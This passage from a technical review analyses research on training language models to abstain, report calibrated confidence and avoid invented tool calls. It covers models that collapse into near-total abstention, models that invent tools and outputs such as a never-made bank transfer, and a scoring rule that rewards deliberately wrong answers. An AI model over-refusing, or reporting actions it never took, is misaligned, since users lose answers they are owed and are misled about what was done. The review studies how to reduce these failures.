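| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 percentage points and right answers by 1.1. Raising it to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by only another 3.6 points and right answers by another 6.1. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best choice, but their measure is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which is what a reward of 0 optimises. A developer who thinks a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good could reasonably choose 0.5.

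Smaller models react more sharply. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two of them on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I Don't Know" as a fifth option. Correct answers earned 1 and wrong ones −1.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
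|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, a random guess among four options did exactly as well on average as abstaining, and neither model abstained. At the highest reward, Granite collapsed into abstaining, even though some questions were still worth answering. Answering was better than abstaining when the chance of being right was above 65%, and with a reward of 0 Granite had been right on 71% of the few questions it answered.

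Jha and colleagues say that rewards for abstaining between −0.25 and 0.3 reduce wrong answers without severe loss of accuracy. Granite's results are hard to reconcile with that claim, and even Qwen lost a lot of accuracy. Before training, Qwen got 65.4% of questions right and 27.3% wrong when it had the option to abstain. Training with a reward of 0.3 lowered the share of right answers by 17.4 points and the share of wrong answers by 17.0. The test set had only about 100 questions, so a rate near 50% could be off by about 10 points either way. The results are therefore too imprecise to identify the best reward, but sampling error of that size doesn't explain Granite's collapse.

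Zhang and colleagues report an even more extreme case, in which search agents trained from scratch with an abstention reward of only 0.05 abstained on 99.9% of questions. Keeping the reward very small therefore does not prevent excessive abstention, as the calculation for groups without a correct answer would predict.

Normalisation can also cancel the effect of a large penalty. Che and colleagues show that when a group of $G$ responses contains one answer and $G-1$ abstentions, the answer gets an advantage of $+\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. With a penalty of 9, a model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. But once it rarely answers, GRPO encourages it to answer whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right.

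### KARL's switching reward

Gao and colleagues designed KARL to avoid collapse by rewarding abstention only on questions that the model currently can't answer. For each question, the method works as follows:

1. The model makes eight attempts, and a judge checks them against the reference answer.
2. If at least one attempt is correct, the question counts as solvable. Correct answers earn +1, while wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1.
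3. If no attempt is correct, the question counts as unsolvable. Abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1.

In the earlier group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, an abstention's advantage falls from +0.71 under TruthRL to −0.38 under KARL. But in the group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, it is +1.73 under both, so the switching reward alone doesn't remove the pressure that leads to collapse.

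KARL deals with this by dividing training into two stages. In the first stage, half of the questions use a binary reward, which gives no update for groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. The other half use the switching reward, so that the model doesn't forget how to abstain. In the second stage, which starts halfway through training, every question uses the switching reward.

The solvability test needs enough attempts to find a right answer if the model can produce one. With four attempts per question, KARL's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 42.7% to 32.2% and abstention rose to 56.8%. Sixteen attempts did no better than eight. *REIN* (2026), a later method that applies a similar test to 16 attempts, treats the result as an estimate that depends on the current model, the number of attempts and the sampling settings. Random guessing can also make a question count as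 solvable when the model knows nothing about it. If the question has four options, eight random guesses would include the right one about 90% of the time.

The table shows Llama's results on Natural Questions, including two reduced versions of KARL. Precision is calculated from the published rates.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted only) | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 41% |
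| Binary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 56% |
| Three-valued reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 75% |
| Switching reward throughout | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% | 72% |
| First stage of KARL throughout | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% | 62% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 72% |

KARL improves both accuracy and reliability over prompting alone, with 4 points more right answers and 38.6 points fewer wrong ones. It is 13.6 points less accurate than a model trained with the binary reward. A model that stayed in the first stage throughout was 7.9 points more accurate than KARL, and about 35% of the extra answers it gave were right. This conflicts with Gao and colleagues' claim that the second stage turns errors into abstentions without sacrificing accuracy.

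The reduced versions suggest that most of the benefit comes from having two stages. Using the switching reward throughout produces nearly the same results as the three-valued reward. Adding the first stage raises the share of questions answered from 50% to 59% with no loss of precision. This is a real improvement because extra answers are normally less reliable than those a model already gave. But the first stage has to include some reward for abstaining. When Gao and colleagues used only the binary reward there, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. Training on questions that the model already got right about 90% of the time had a similar effect.

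KARL's advantage over the three-valued reward is harder to judge, because the two methods have different break-even points. Under the switching reward, an abstention earns +1 only if the other seven attempts contain no right answer. If the model nearly always answers, and is right with probability $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^7$. Judged by average reward alone, answering pays when

$$p > (1-p)^7$$

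which is true above about 20%. The point rises to about 31% if the model abstains half the time, but it remains well below TruthRL's 50%. KARL should therefore answer more questions even if it is no better at recognizing its errors. It gave 13 more answers per 100 than the three-valued version, and 60% of them were right. A three-valued reward with −0.6 for abstaining would also have a break-even point of 20%, which would make it a fairer rival, but Gao and colleagues tested only the version with 0.

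### The missing equal-coverage test

Neither Wei and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues compared their method with a binary-trained model that used a confidence threshold to reach the same coverage. On Natural Questions, KARL answered 59.4% of the questions and got 42.7% of all questions right. If the binary-trained model kept a random selection of its answers at that coverage, it would get 33.4% right. If its confidence perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, it would keep all its right answers and score 56.3%. To match KARL, it would have to withhold about 41 answers per 100, no more than a third of them right.

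The published results don't settle whether it could. Wei and colleagues come closest by comparing the original Llama model with the TruthRL version at different levels of confidence. The original model gave many wrong answers even when its confidence was high, which suggests a threshold on that measure would work poorly. Agreement between repeated answers might work better, and a fair test would apply it to the binary-trained model. Forcing KARL to answer every question would also show how much of the 13.6-point gap is knowledge the model still has but withholds.

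### Adjusting the advantage after normalisation

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps TruthRL's rewards but changes the advantage of abstaining. The researchers had first tried varying the abstention reward with the question's difficulty. This also changed the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, which reduced the advantage of correct answers on hard questions, and average accuracy fell by 0.76 points. TIAR therefore calculates the advantages in the usual way and then adds $1 - 2\hat p$ to each abstention's advantage, where $\hat p$ is the share of the group's answers that are correct.

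The table shows the advantage of an abstention in three groups of eight attempts, two of which are abstentions.

| Other six attempts | Binary reward | TruthRL | KARL's switching reward | TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 correct, 6 wrong | 0 | +1.73 | +1.73 | +2.73 |
| 1 correct, 5 wrong | −0.38 | +0.71 | −0.38 | +1.37 |
| 4 correct, 2 wrong | −1.00 | −0.30 | −1.00 | −0.63 |

When the model is right only occasionally, KARL discourages abstaining because the model can find the answer, while TIAR encourages it because most attempts failed. TIAR also encourages abstaining more strongly in groups with no correct answer, so it might make collapse more likely on data as hard as Natural Questions. Pan and colleagues' main set-up, which trained on 656 CRAG questions for 20 steps, doesn't test this.

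The reported gains are small. On AbstentionBench, TIAR had a higher abstention F1 than TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets. This score combines the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains with the share of its abstentions that are justified. If a coin toss decided the winner on each dataset, TIAR would win at least 17 about 36% of the time. Average accuracy was nearly the same (72.6% against 72.7%), and each result comes from a single training run.

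### Effects on reasoning

Gao and colleagues also tested their models on the maths problems in GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks. They had trained the models only on factual questions, without written reasoning, so these tests show whether abstention training damages reasoning that a model already has. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Training | GSM8K right | GSM8K abstained | BBH right | BBH wrong | BBH abstained |
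|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted only) | 83.7% | 0.5% | 64.3% | 33.6% | 2.1% |
| Binary reward | 85.2% | 0.0% | 63.2% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| Three-valued reward | 85.5% | 3.0% | 53.4% | 18.5% | 28.1% |
| KARL | 86.1% | 1.3% | 62.5% | 26.2% | 11.3% |

On GSM8K, accuracy held up under every reward. On BBH, the three-valued reward lowered Llama's accuracy by 10.9 points compared with prompting, while KARL lowered it by 1.8. Compared with the binary reward, KARL reduced Llama's right answers by less than one point and its wrong answers by more than ten, a far better trade-off than on Natural Questions. Qwen's results on BBH were less favourable, with 67.8% right under KARL and 71.5% under the binary reward.

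Wei and colleagues similarly found that TruthRL raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, from 83.0% to 84.6% and reduced wrong answers from 16.3% to 12.7%. R-Tuning, a supervised fine-tuning method that trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it failed before training, did far worse. It made Llama abstain on 91.3% of the problems, most of which Llama could solve before the training.

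Training on reasoning problems is a harder test of a three-valued reward. Jha and colleagues tried it with Granite on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. With an abstention reward of −0.25, accuracy rose from 46.0% to 66.0%, but the model never abstained. It had abstained on only 0.03% of problems before this training, so GRPO had almost no abstentions to reinforce. Teaching the model to abstain first, through a fine-tuning method called R-Tuning, made it worse at mathematics. After R-Tuning and reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.95, it answered nearly every problem but got only 25.2% right, which suggests that it had lost ability and not just become more cautious. With an abstention reward of 0 instead, it abstained on 96.1% of problems. None of the versions they report both improved at mathematics and learned to abstain, although a 2-billion-parameter model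 may have less capacity to do both than a larger one.

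## Rewards for accurate confidence

A model can answer every question and state how likely each answer is to be right, instead of abstaining. The user then decides which answers to trust, so one model can serve both a quiz team that wants guesses and a pharmacist who doesn't. In experiments, rewards for accurate confidence have made stated probabilities much more trustworthy, but researchers disagree about whether this improvement makes the answers less accurate.

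### Scoring a stated probability

Suppose a model answers a question and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Let $a$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A scoring rule turns $q$ and $a$ into a penalty. The rule is proper if the model can expect the lowest penalty by reporting its true chance of being right, $p$. The best-known example is the Brier score, $(q-a)^2$, which dates from a 1950 paper on checking weather forecasts. Its expected value is

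$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the expected penalty is lowest when $q = p$. A model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.25 if it reports 50% and 0.30 if it reports 100%.

Some penalties that look sensible aren't proper. Under the absolute error, $|q-a|$, a model with a 70% chance of being correct has an expected penalty of 0.42 if it reports 70% but only 0.30 if it reports 100%, so it does best by claiming certainty. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that even a proper rule doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of success.

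Researchers usually judge stated confidence by two measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 when confidence carries no information and 1 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. Its confidence is accurate on average but useless for choosing which answers to withhold, so AUROC matters more for abstention.

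### Confidence after ordinary reasoning training

A binary reward ignores stated confidence, so it doesn't discourage confident mistakes. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* by using GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics with thinking mode off. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model was almost equally confident in all its answers.

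Confidence can rise without increasing calibration error, because accuracy rises too. The table compares models before and after training with a binary reward. It adds results from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on HotpotQA and on mathematics.

| Training and test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
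| HotpotQA, tested on six other sets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Maths, tested on maths | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
| Maths, tested on five other sets | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.52 |
| Maths (Qwen3-8B), stated confidence | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.61 → 0.53 |
| Maths (Qwen3-8B), token probabilities | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.80 → 0.75 |

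ECE fell on the kind of task used in training, because accuracy caught up with confidence that was already too high, but it rose on other tasks. AUROC fell in every row, though sometimes only slightly. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also reports that this kind of measure worsens under GRPO as accuracy improves. The most consistent harm is therefore that confidence becomes a worse guide to which answers are wrong.

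Ma and colleagues base their claim of growing overconfidence partly on a variant of ECE that counts only groups whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. They report that it rose from 0.312 to 0.362. But by their formula, this variant can't be larger than ECE, which was 0.248 for the same trained model, so the published figures must come from some other calculation.

### RLCR's combined reward

RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, is Damani and colleagues' method. It adds the Brier score to the ordinary reward:

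$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, while a wrong one earns −0.81. At 10% confidence, the rewards are 0.19 and −0.01. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model reports $p$ as its confidence, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises with $p$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting $p$ for that answer. Damani and colleagues prove this result and extend it to other proper scoring rules with bounded penalties.

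The logarithmic score is proper but unbounded. If it replaces the Brier score, an honest answer has a negative expected reward unless its chance of being right is above about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets exactly 0, which is a better reward than an honest answer can expect below that threshold. Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a toy task where a model predicts the next draw from five options after seeing up to five earlier draws. The model trained with the logarithmic score chose an invalid option almost every time and got 0% right, compared with 34.4% for RLCR. A model trained with the logarithmic score on HotpotQA still got 59.5% right, so the failure isn't inevitable.

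For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues took 20,000 HotpotQA questions and removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer each one. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score. The table compares RLCR with binary-reward training, both on its own and with a separate classifier. The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first model's answer is right.

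| Test | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Binary reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets | Binary reward and classifier | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Six other sets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Maths | Binary reward and classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
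| Maths | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

This comparison comes close to the equal-coverage test missing from the work on abstention rewards, because a developer could use the classifier to withhold the binary-trained model's least certain answers. RLCR does only slightly better than the classifier on HotpotQA, and it is worse than the classifier at telling right answers from wrong ones on maths. A short round of fine-tuning on written uncertainty analyses before RLCR raised the maths AUROC to 0.78. But it lowered accuracy on other tasks to 43.8%, partly because the model started putting arbitrary numbers in its answers. A one-line warning in the prompt brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

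RLCR's advantage is clearest on unfamiliar tasks, and it needs only one model. However, its ECE on those tasks is still large, at 0.21, and it sometimes assigns high confidence to several contradictory answers.

The reward matters more than the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues removed the analysis from RLCR's responses on HotpotQA, its ECE rose only to 0.09. Adding an analysis to the binary-trained model's responses reduced its ECE only to 0.34. They also trained a model with a three-valued reward and then told it never to abstain. Its ECE was 0.31, which they attribute to the reward teaching the model only whether its confidence was above or below one threshold.

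### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues reran RLCR on Qwen3-8B and found that it improved calibration but lowered accuracy. They found the same for CCGSPG, a method from Liu, Wang and Xu (2025), in *C²GSPG*, that takes confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in a response rather than asking the model to state it. If a response $o$ to question $x$ has $|o|$ tokens, its confidence is

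$$c = \pi_\theta(o \mid x)^{1/|o|}$$

CCGSPG adds a term, weighted by $\beta$, that pushes this confidence towards 1 for right responses and towards 0 for wrong ones. Liu and colleagues prove that, with binary rewards, this term and the accuracy term always push a given response in the same direction. But an update combines many responses that share parameters, so the two terms may still conflict overall.

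Liu and colleagues reported better results than the rerun. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, CCGSPG raised average accuracy from GRPO's 42.8% to 44.6% at the lowest $\beta$ and 43.4% at the highest. ECE fell only from 0.501 to 0.491 and 0.464, respectively, so the model remained badly overconfident. They attribute the lower accuracy at a high $\beta$ to overly large updates rather than a conflict between accuracy and calibration.

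Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimisation), separates the two goals within each response:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker and a stated confidence.
2. The reasoning and answer tokens get an advantage based only on whether the answer is right.
3. The confidence tokens get an advantage based on how close the stated confidence is to a target.
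4. A mask keeps each advantage away from the other tokens.

The target is halfway between the response's own result (1 or 0) and the share of right answers in its group. In a group of eight with two right answers, the target is 0.625 for a right answer and 0.125 for a wrong one. Using the group's share makes the target less random.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Source of confidence | Mean accuracy | ECE |
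|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stated | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| GRPO | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| RLCR | Stated | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| CCGSPG | Token probabilities | 57.6% | 0.230 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8% | 0.128 |

All figures are averages over five sets of maths problems. DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy and cut ECE from the untrained model's 0.435 to 0.128. Compared with GRPO, it reduced ECE by about two thirds using stated confidence, or by about half using token probabilities. RLCR was 3.9 points less accurate than ordinary GRPO, but only 0.9 points less accurate than the same GRPO model when prompted to state its confidence.

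Ma and colleagues prove that stated confidence under DCPO converges on the true chance of being right, but their proof assumes a proper scoring rule, and the absolute error in DCPO's reward isn't one. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time and can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones. Its confidence targets average about 0.85 for right attempts and 0.35 for wrong ones. Under absolute error, its best report is the more common target, 0.85, rather than the true 0.7. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the mixed target is a problem even with squared error, because it pulls the confidence in each answer towards the average for the question.

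### Testing the claim of a fundamental conflict

Ma and colleagues attribute RLCR's lost accuracy to a "fundamental" conflict between accuracy and calibration. For a given question, let $R$ be 1 if a response is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $f$ be the confidence attached to it. Accuracy $a$ is the average of $R$ over all the responses the model might write, and mean confidence $c$ is the average of $f$. A calibration loss $\ell(c,a)$ grows as the gap between $c$ and $a$ widens.

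The gradients $\nabla a$ and $\nabla c$ are the directions in which changing the parameters raises accuracy and mean confidence. Two goals conflict if the inner product of their directions is negative, since a small step towards one then sets back the other. Ma and colleagues use an inner product under which $\langle \nabla a, \nabla c\rangle = \mathrm{Cov}(R,f)$. This equality is exact only if the model can adjust the probability of each response freely. They conclude that

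$$\langle \nabla a, -\nabla \ell \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,f)$$

This is negative when the model is overconfident and its correct responses tend to have higher confidence than its incorrect ones. Intuitively, the model can lower its mean confidence by writing its most confident responses less often, which are also more likely to be correct.

But the formula holds accuracy fixed, even though writing different responses changes both accuracy and confidence. The longer proof in the appendix defines the loss as a function of both but differentiates only through confidence. It cites an "Assumption 3" to justify this step, but the proposition lists only two assumptions.

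Restoring the missing term reverses the result for a squared gap. If $\ell = (c-a)^2$, differentiating through both quantities gives

$$\langle \nabla a, -\nabla \ell \rangle = -2(c-a)\big(\mathrm{Cov}(R,f) - \mathrm{Var}(R)\big)$$

The covariance equals $a(1-a)$ times the difference between mean confidence on right responses and on wrong ones. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so that difference is at most 1, and the covariance can't exceed $\mathrm{Var}(R) = a(1-a)$. The product is therefore never negative when $c$ is greater than $a$. For a model that is right 40% of the time, with confidence of 0.9 when right and 0.8 when wrong, the inner product is about −0.02 if accuracy is held fixed and about +0.19 if the change in accuracy is included.

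An overconfident model can close the gap between its confidence and its accuracy by getting more answers right, so the two goals can support each other. The conflict depends on treating accuracy as a fixed target and isn't "fundamental" to training for both. RLCR doesn't hold accuracy fixed, because it scores each response against that response's own result. Whatever the stated confidence, the reward is at least 0 for a right answer and at most 0 for a wrong one.

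### How RLCR could still lose accuracy

Damani and colleagues' theorem identifies the best outcome but doesn't establish whether training will reach it. RLCR applies one advantage to the whole response, so the confidence score also affects the reasoning tokens. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are right, seven with 90% confidence and one with 95%. A binary reward produces no update. RLCR gives rewards of 0.99 and 0.9975, and dividing by the standard deviation turns that difference into an advantage of +2.65 for the eighth attempt. Training then strongly reinforces the eighth attempt's reasoning, even though the other seven were equally correct.

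Damani and colleagues removed this division and sampled 32 responses to each question. Ma and colleagues sampled eight and describe GRPO with the division in place, which may explain part of the disagreement. Removing the division also weakens the effect of rare successes on hard problems. At 10% confidence, a right answer earns only 0.2 more than a wrong one, compared with 1 under a binary reward.

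One of Ma and colleagues' experiments points to noisy updates rather than opposing goals. When they stopped separating the two rewards in DCPO, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258. If the goals were simply opposed, we would expect one to improve at the other's expense, but both got worse.

### Later reruns

Two other groups have since rerun RLCR on Qwen3-8B. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) tested it on science questions. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used the same maths training data as Ma and colleagues and also reran DCPO. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with training for accuracy alone.

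| Study | Model | Test | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | −0.9 | not tested |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | −0.2 | not tested |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | −0.9 | not tested |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Maths | −3.9 | +0.4 |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Maths | −3.5 | 0.0 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Maths | −4.5 | +0.2 |
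| *The Illusion of Certainty* | Qwen3-8B | Science | −8.7 | not tested |
| Ni and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Maths | −9.9 | −5.0 |

Both methods do best in tests by their own designers, who may have tuned them more carefully than others did. The claim that DCPO matches GRPO's accuracy therefore still needs independent support. Some of the maths sets have only 30 to 45 problems, so small differences could be due to chance, but every group found at least a small loss of accuracy with RLCR.

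Ni and colleagues argue that even separate rewards can interfere when they update the same parameters. Their alternative, CoCal, leaves GRPO unchanged and trains a small second network to predict from the model's internal activations whether each response is right. Its ECE was 0.096, compared with 0.105 for RLCR and 0.139 for DCPO, and its AUROC was 0.896, compared with 0.857 for RLCR and 0.831 for DCPO. CoCal preserves accuracy by design, but it requires access to the model's activations and doesn't improve the confidence the model itself states.

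Fan and colleagues instead blame having the model write its confidence as text. In their tests, models trained with GRPO, RLCR or DCPO effectively used fewer than ten distinct confidence values, so right and wrong answers often had the same confidence. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens and uses their relative probability as the confidence, which ordinary gradient descent can adjust directly. They report that CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods they compared on maths and code. CREDO still trains one set of parameters for both goals, so the result, if others can reproduce it, would be evidence against the idea that sharing parameters must reduce accuracy.

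Sometimes the reward barely changes stated confidence. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), an RLCR-style reward left Qwen3-14B's mean confidence between 0.91 and 0.93 over 437 training steps, while accuracy ranged from 69% to 81%, though the researchers had done little tuning. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the confidence values that a model already produces, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning improves calibration under both RLCR and DCPO.

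### Using confidence to abstain or call a tool

A developer can make a model abstain by applying a threshold $t$ to its stated confidence, and *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how closely this relates to a reward for abstaining. Take a three-valued reward of $1-t$ for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, so that answering pays above $t$. A model that states confidence $q$ answers at every threshold below $q$ and abstains at every threshold above it. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its reward is

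$$\int_0^q (1-t)\,dt = q - \tfrac{1}{2}q^2 \;\text{ if right}, \qquad \int_0^q (-t)\,dt = -\tfrac{1}{2}q^2 \;\text{ if wrong}$$

Doubling these gives $1-(1-q)^2$ and $-q^2$, which are RLCR's rewards. RLCR therefore trains a model for every threshold at once, while TruthRL's reward suits only a threshold of 50%.

Applying a threshold to a model's stated confidence can work better than telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes a benchmark, RiskEval, on which models abstained about equally often regardless of the penalty given in the prompt. Applying a threshold to their stated confidence afterwards improved their scores. The paper also cites work in which models trained for one particular penalty beat an external threshold when that penalty was high. Training for abstention may therefore be worthwhile when the penalty for errors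 is especially high and known in advance.

Confidence can also guide tool use. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that answers directly when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise uses its tools. The survey distinguishes confidence in the decision to call a tool from confidence in the final answer. The two can be wrong in opposite directions, and the mistakes have different consequences, so each needs its own calibration and threshold. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) applies a calibration reward to search agents that state a confidence from 0 to 100 with their final answer.

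A reward for accurate confidence doesn't by itself discourage invented tool calls. In the clock example, RLCR gives a reward of 0 for a made-up time with zero confidence, the same as for admitting that no clock is available. It penalizes the model for stating confidence in the invented result, but not for inventing the call. Low stated confidence might be enough to warn a user who asked for the time, but it does little for a user who asked for a bank transfer that was never made.

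## Preference optimisation for honest tool use

Preference training can target invented tool calls directly, which a reward for accurate confidence cannot. A developer pairs an honest admission with an invented call and trains the model to prefer the admission. When Yin and colleagues tried this, their model invented far fewer tools but lost about half of the task reward it had gained from reinforcement learning. Other groups have reduced invented calls with little or no loss, but none started with a model already trained with reinforcement learning to reason with tools.

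### Pairs for both aims

If the preferred response in every pair were an admission rather than a tool call, the model could learn to refuse everything. Yin and colleagues therefore used two kinds of pair.

| Situation | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| The necessary tool is missing | Admit that the tool isn't available | Invent the tool and its output |
| The necessary tool is available | Call it correctly | Evasively refuse |

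A model has to check the tool list to do well on both kinds of pair, because always refusing gets the second kind wrong and always calling gets the first kind wrong.

A preference pair records which response is better, but not by how much. With DPO, the developer balances the two aims mainly by choosing how many pairs of each kind to include.

### The test on ReCall-7B

Yin and colleagues tested two remedies on ReCall-7B, the version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct they had trained to reason and call tools. The first was an extra line in the system prompt: "You must not use any tools that are not explicitly provided to you." The second was DPO on the two kinds of pair. The table also includes the original model and the version trained without written reasoning.

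| Model | No tool | Distractor | SynTool reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| ReCall-7B | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| ReCall-7B with the extra instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| ReCall-7B after DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The instruction made almost no difference. In the no-tool condition it prevented about 8 hallucinations in 296 requests, which could be chance. Its wording may partly explain the result in the distractor condition, because the prompt explicitly provides the irrelevant tool, so a model that calls it hasn't broken the rule. The instruction also doesn't specify what the model should do instead.

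DPO had a much larger effect. It reversed 62% of the rise in no-tool hallucination that ReCall training had caused, but also 48% of the gain in reward. The resulting model still gets a higher reward than the original (0.34 against 0.22) but also hallucinates more (55.8% against 34.8%).

A developer could get nearly the same result without any honesty training by sending a random 35% of requests to ReCall-7B and the rest to the model trained without written reasoning. The average reward would be 0.34, the same as after DPO, and the hallucination rates would be about 59% with no tool and 76% with a distractor. DPO's rates are only 3 to 5 percentage points lower, so it seems to have taught the model little about recognizing when a tool is missing. Comparing DPO with earlier checkpoints of ReCall-7B would be more practical. If the checkpoint with a reward near 0.34 hallucinated on fewer than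 55.8% of no-tool requests, stopping training early would have worked better than DPO.

A single DPO run can't establish the claim in Yin and colleagues' abstract that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility". They would need to vary the strength of DPO, the length of training and the mix of pairs to find the lowest hallucination rate achievable at each level of reward. They don't report how many pairs they used, where the responses came from, the ratio of the two kinds of pair or the value of $\beta$. They also acknowledge that they didn't try other remedies, such as new reward designs. Ravikumar nevertheless repeats the result as a trade-off with no known resolution.

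The lower reward is also ambiguous, because the DPO model may refuse SynTool tasks that it could complete, or it may attempt them and fail more often. Counting its refusals on those tasks would help distinguish over-abstention from lost ability.

### Relign's alternatives to a tool call

An agent that can only choose among tool calls has no good option when none of its tools fits. Relign (Xu et al., ICML 2025) adds a `ChangeTools` action, which requests different tools, and a `TalkToUser` action, which requests missing information from the user. Xu et al. call these "indecisive actions" and rank them below a correct tool call but above a hallucinated one.

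Training has two stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to use the new actions. Of 10,000 tasks from ToolBench, a large set of tool-use examples, 4,000 stay unchanged. Another 3,000 have their tools replaced, so that the right response is `ChangeTools`, and 3,000 lack a necessary detail, so that the right response is `TalkToUser`.
2. The fine-tuned model then works through the same tasks, producing ten samples in each round. GPT-4o sorts the responses into correct calls, indecisive actions and hallucinated calls. Each category is paired with those ranked below it, and the model trains on the pairs with DPO. This stage used between 14,000 and 19,000 pairs, depending on the model.

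The test set, RelyToolBench, contains 348 solvable tasks, 262 tasks that lack a necessary detail and 348 that come with unsuitable tools. The table gives hallucination rates and reliable pass rates. The reliable pass rate excludes successes that depend on a hallucinated call. Both models had already been trained on 5,000 ordinary ToolBench examples. StepTool is a reinforcement learning method that rewards individual steps.

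| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B: reliable pass | Qwen2.5-7B: hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B: reliable pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
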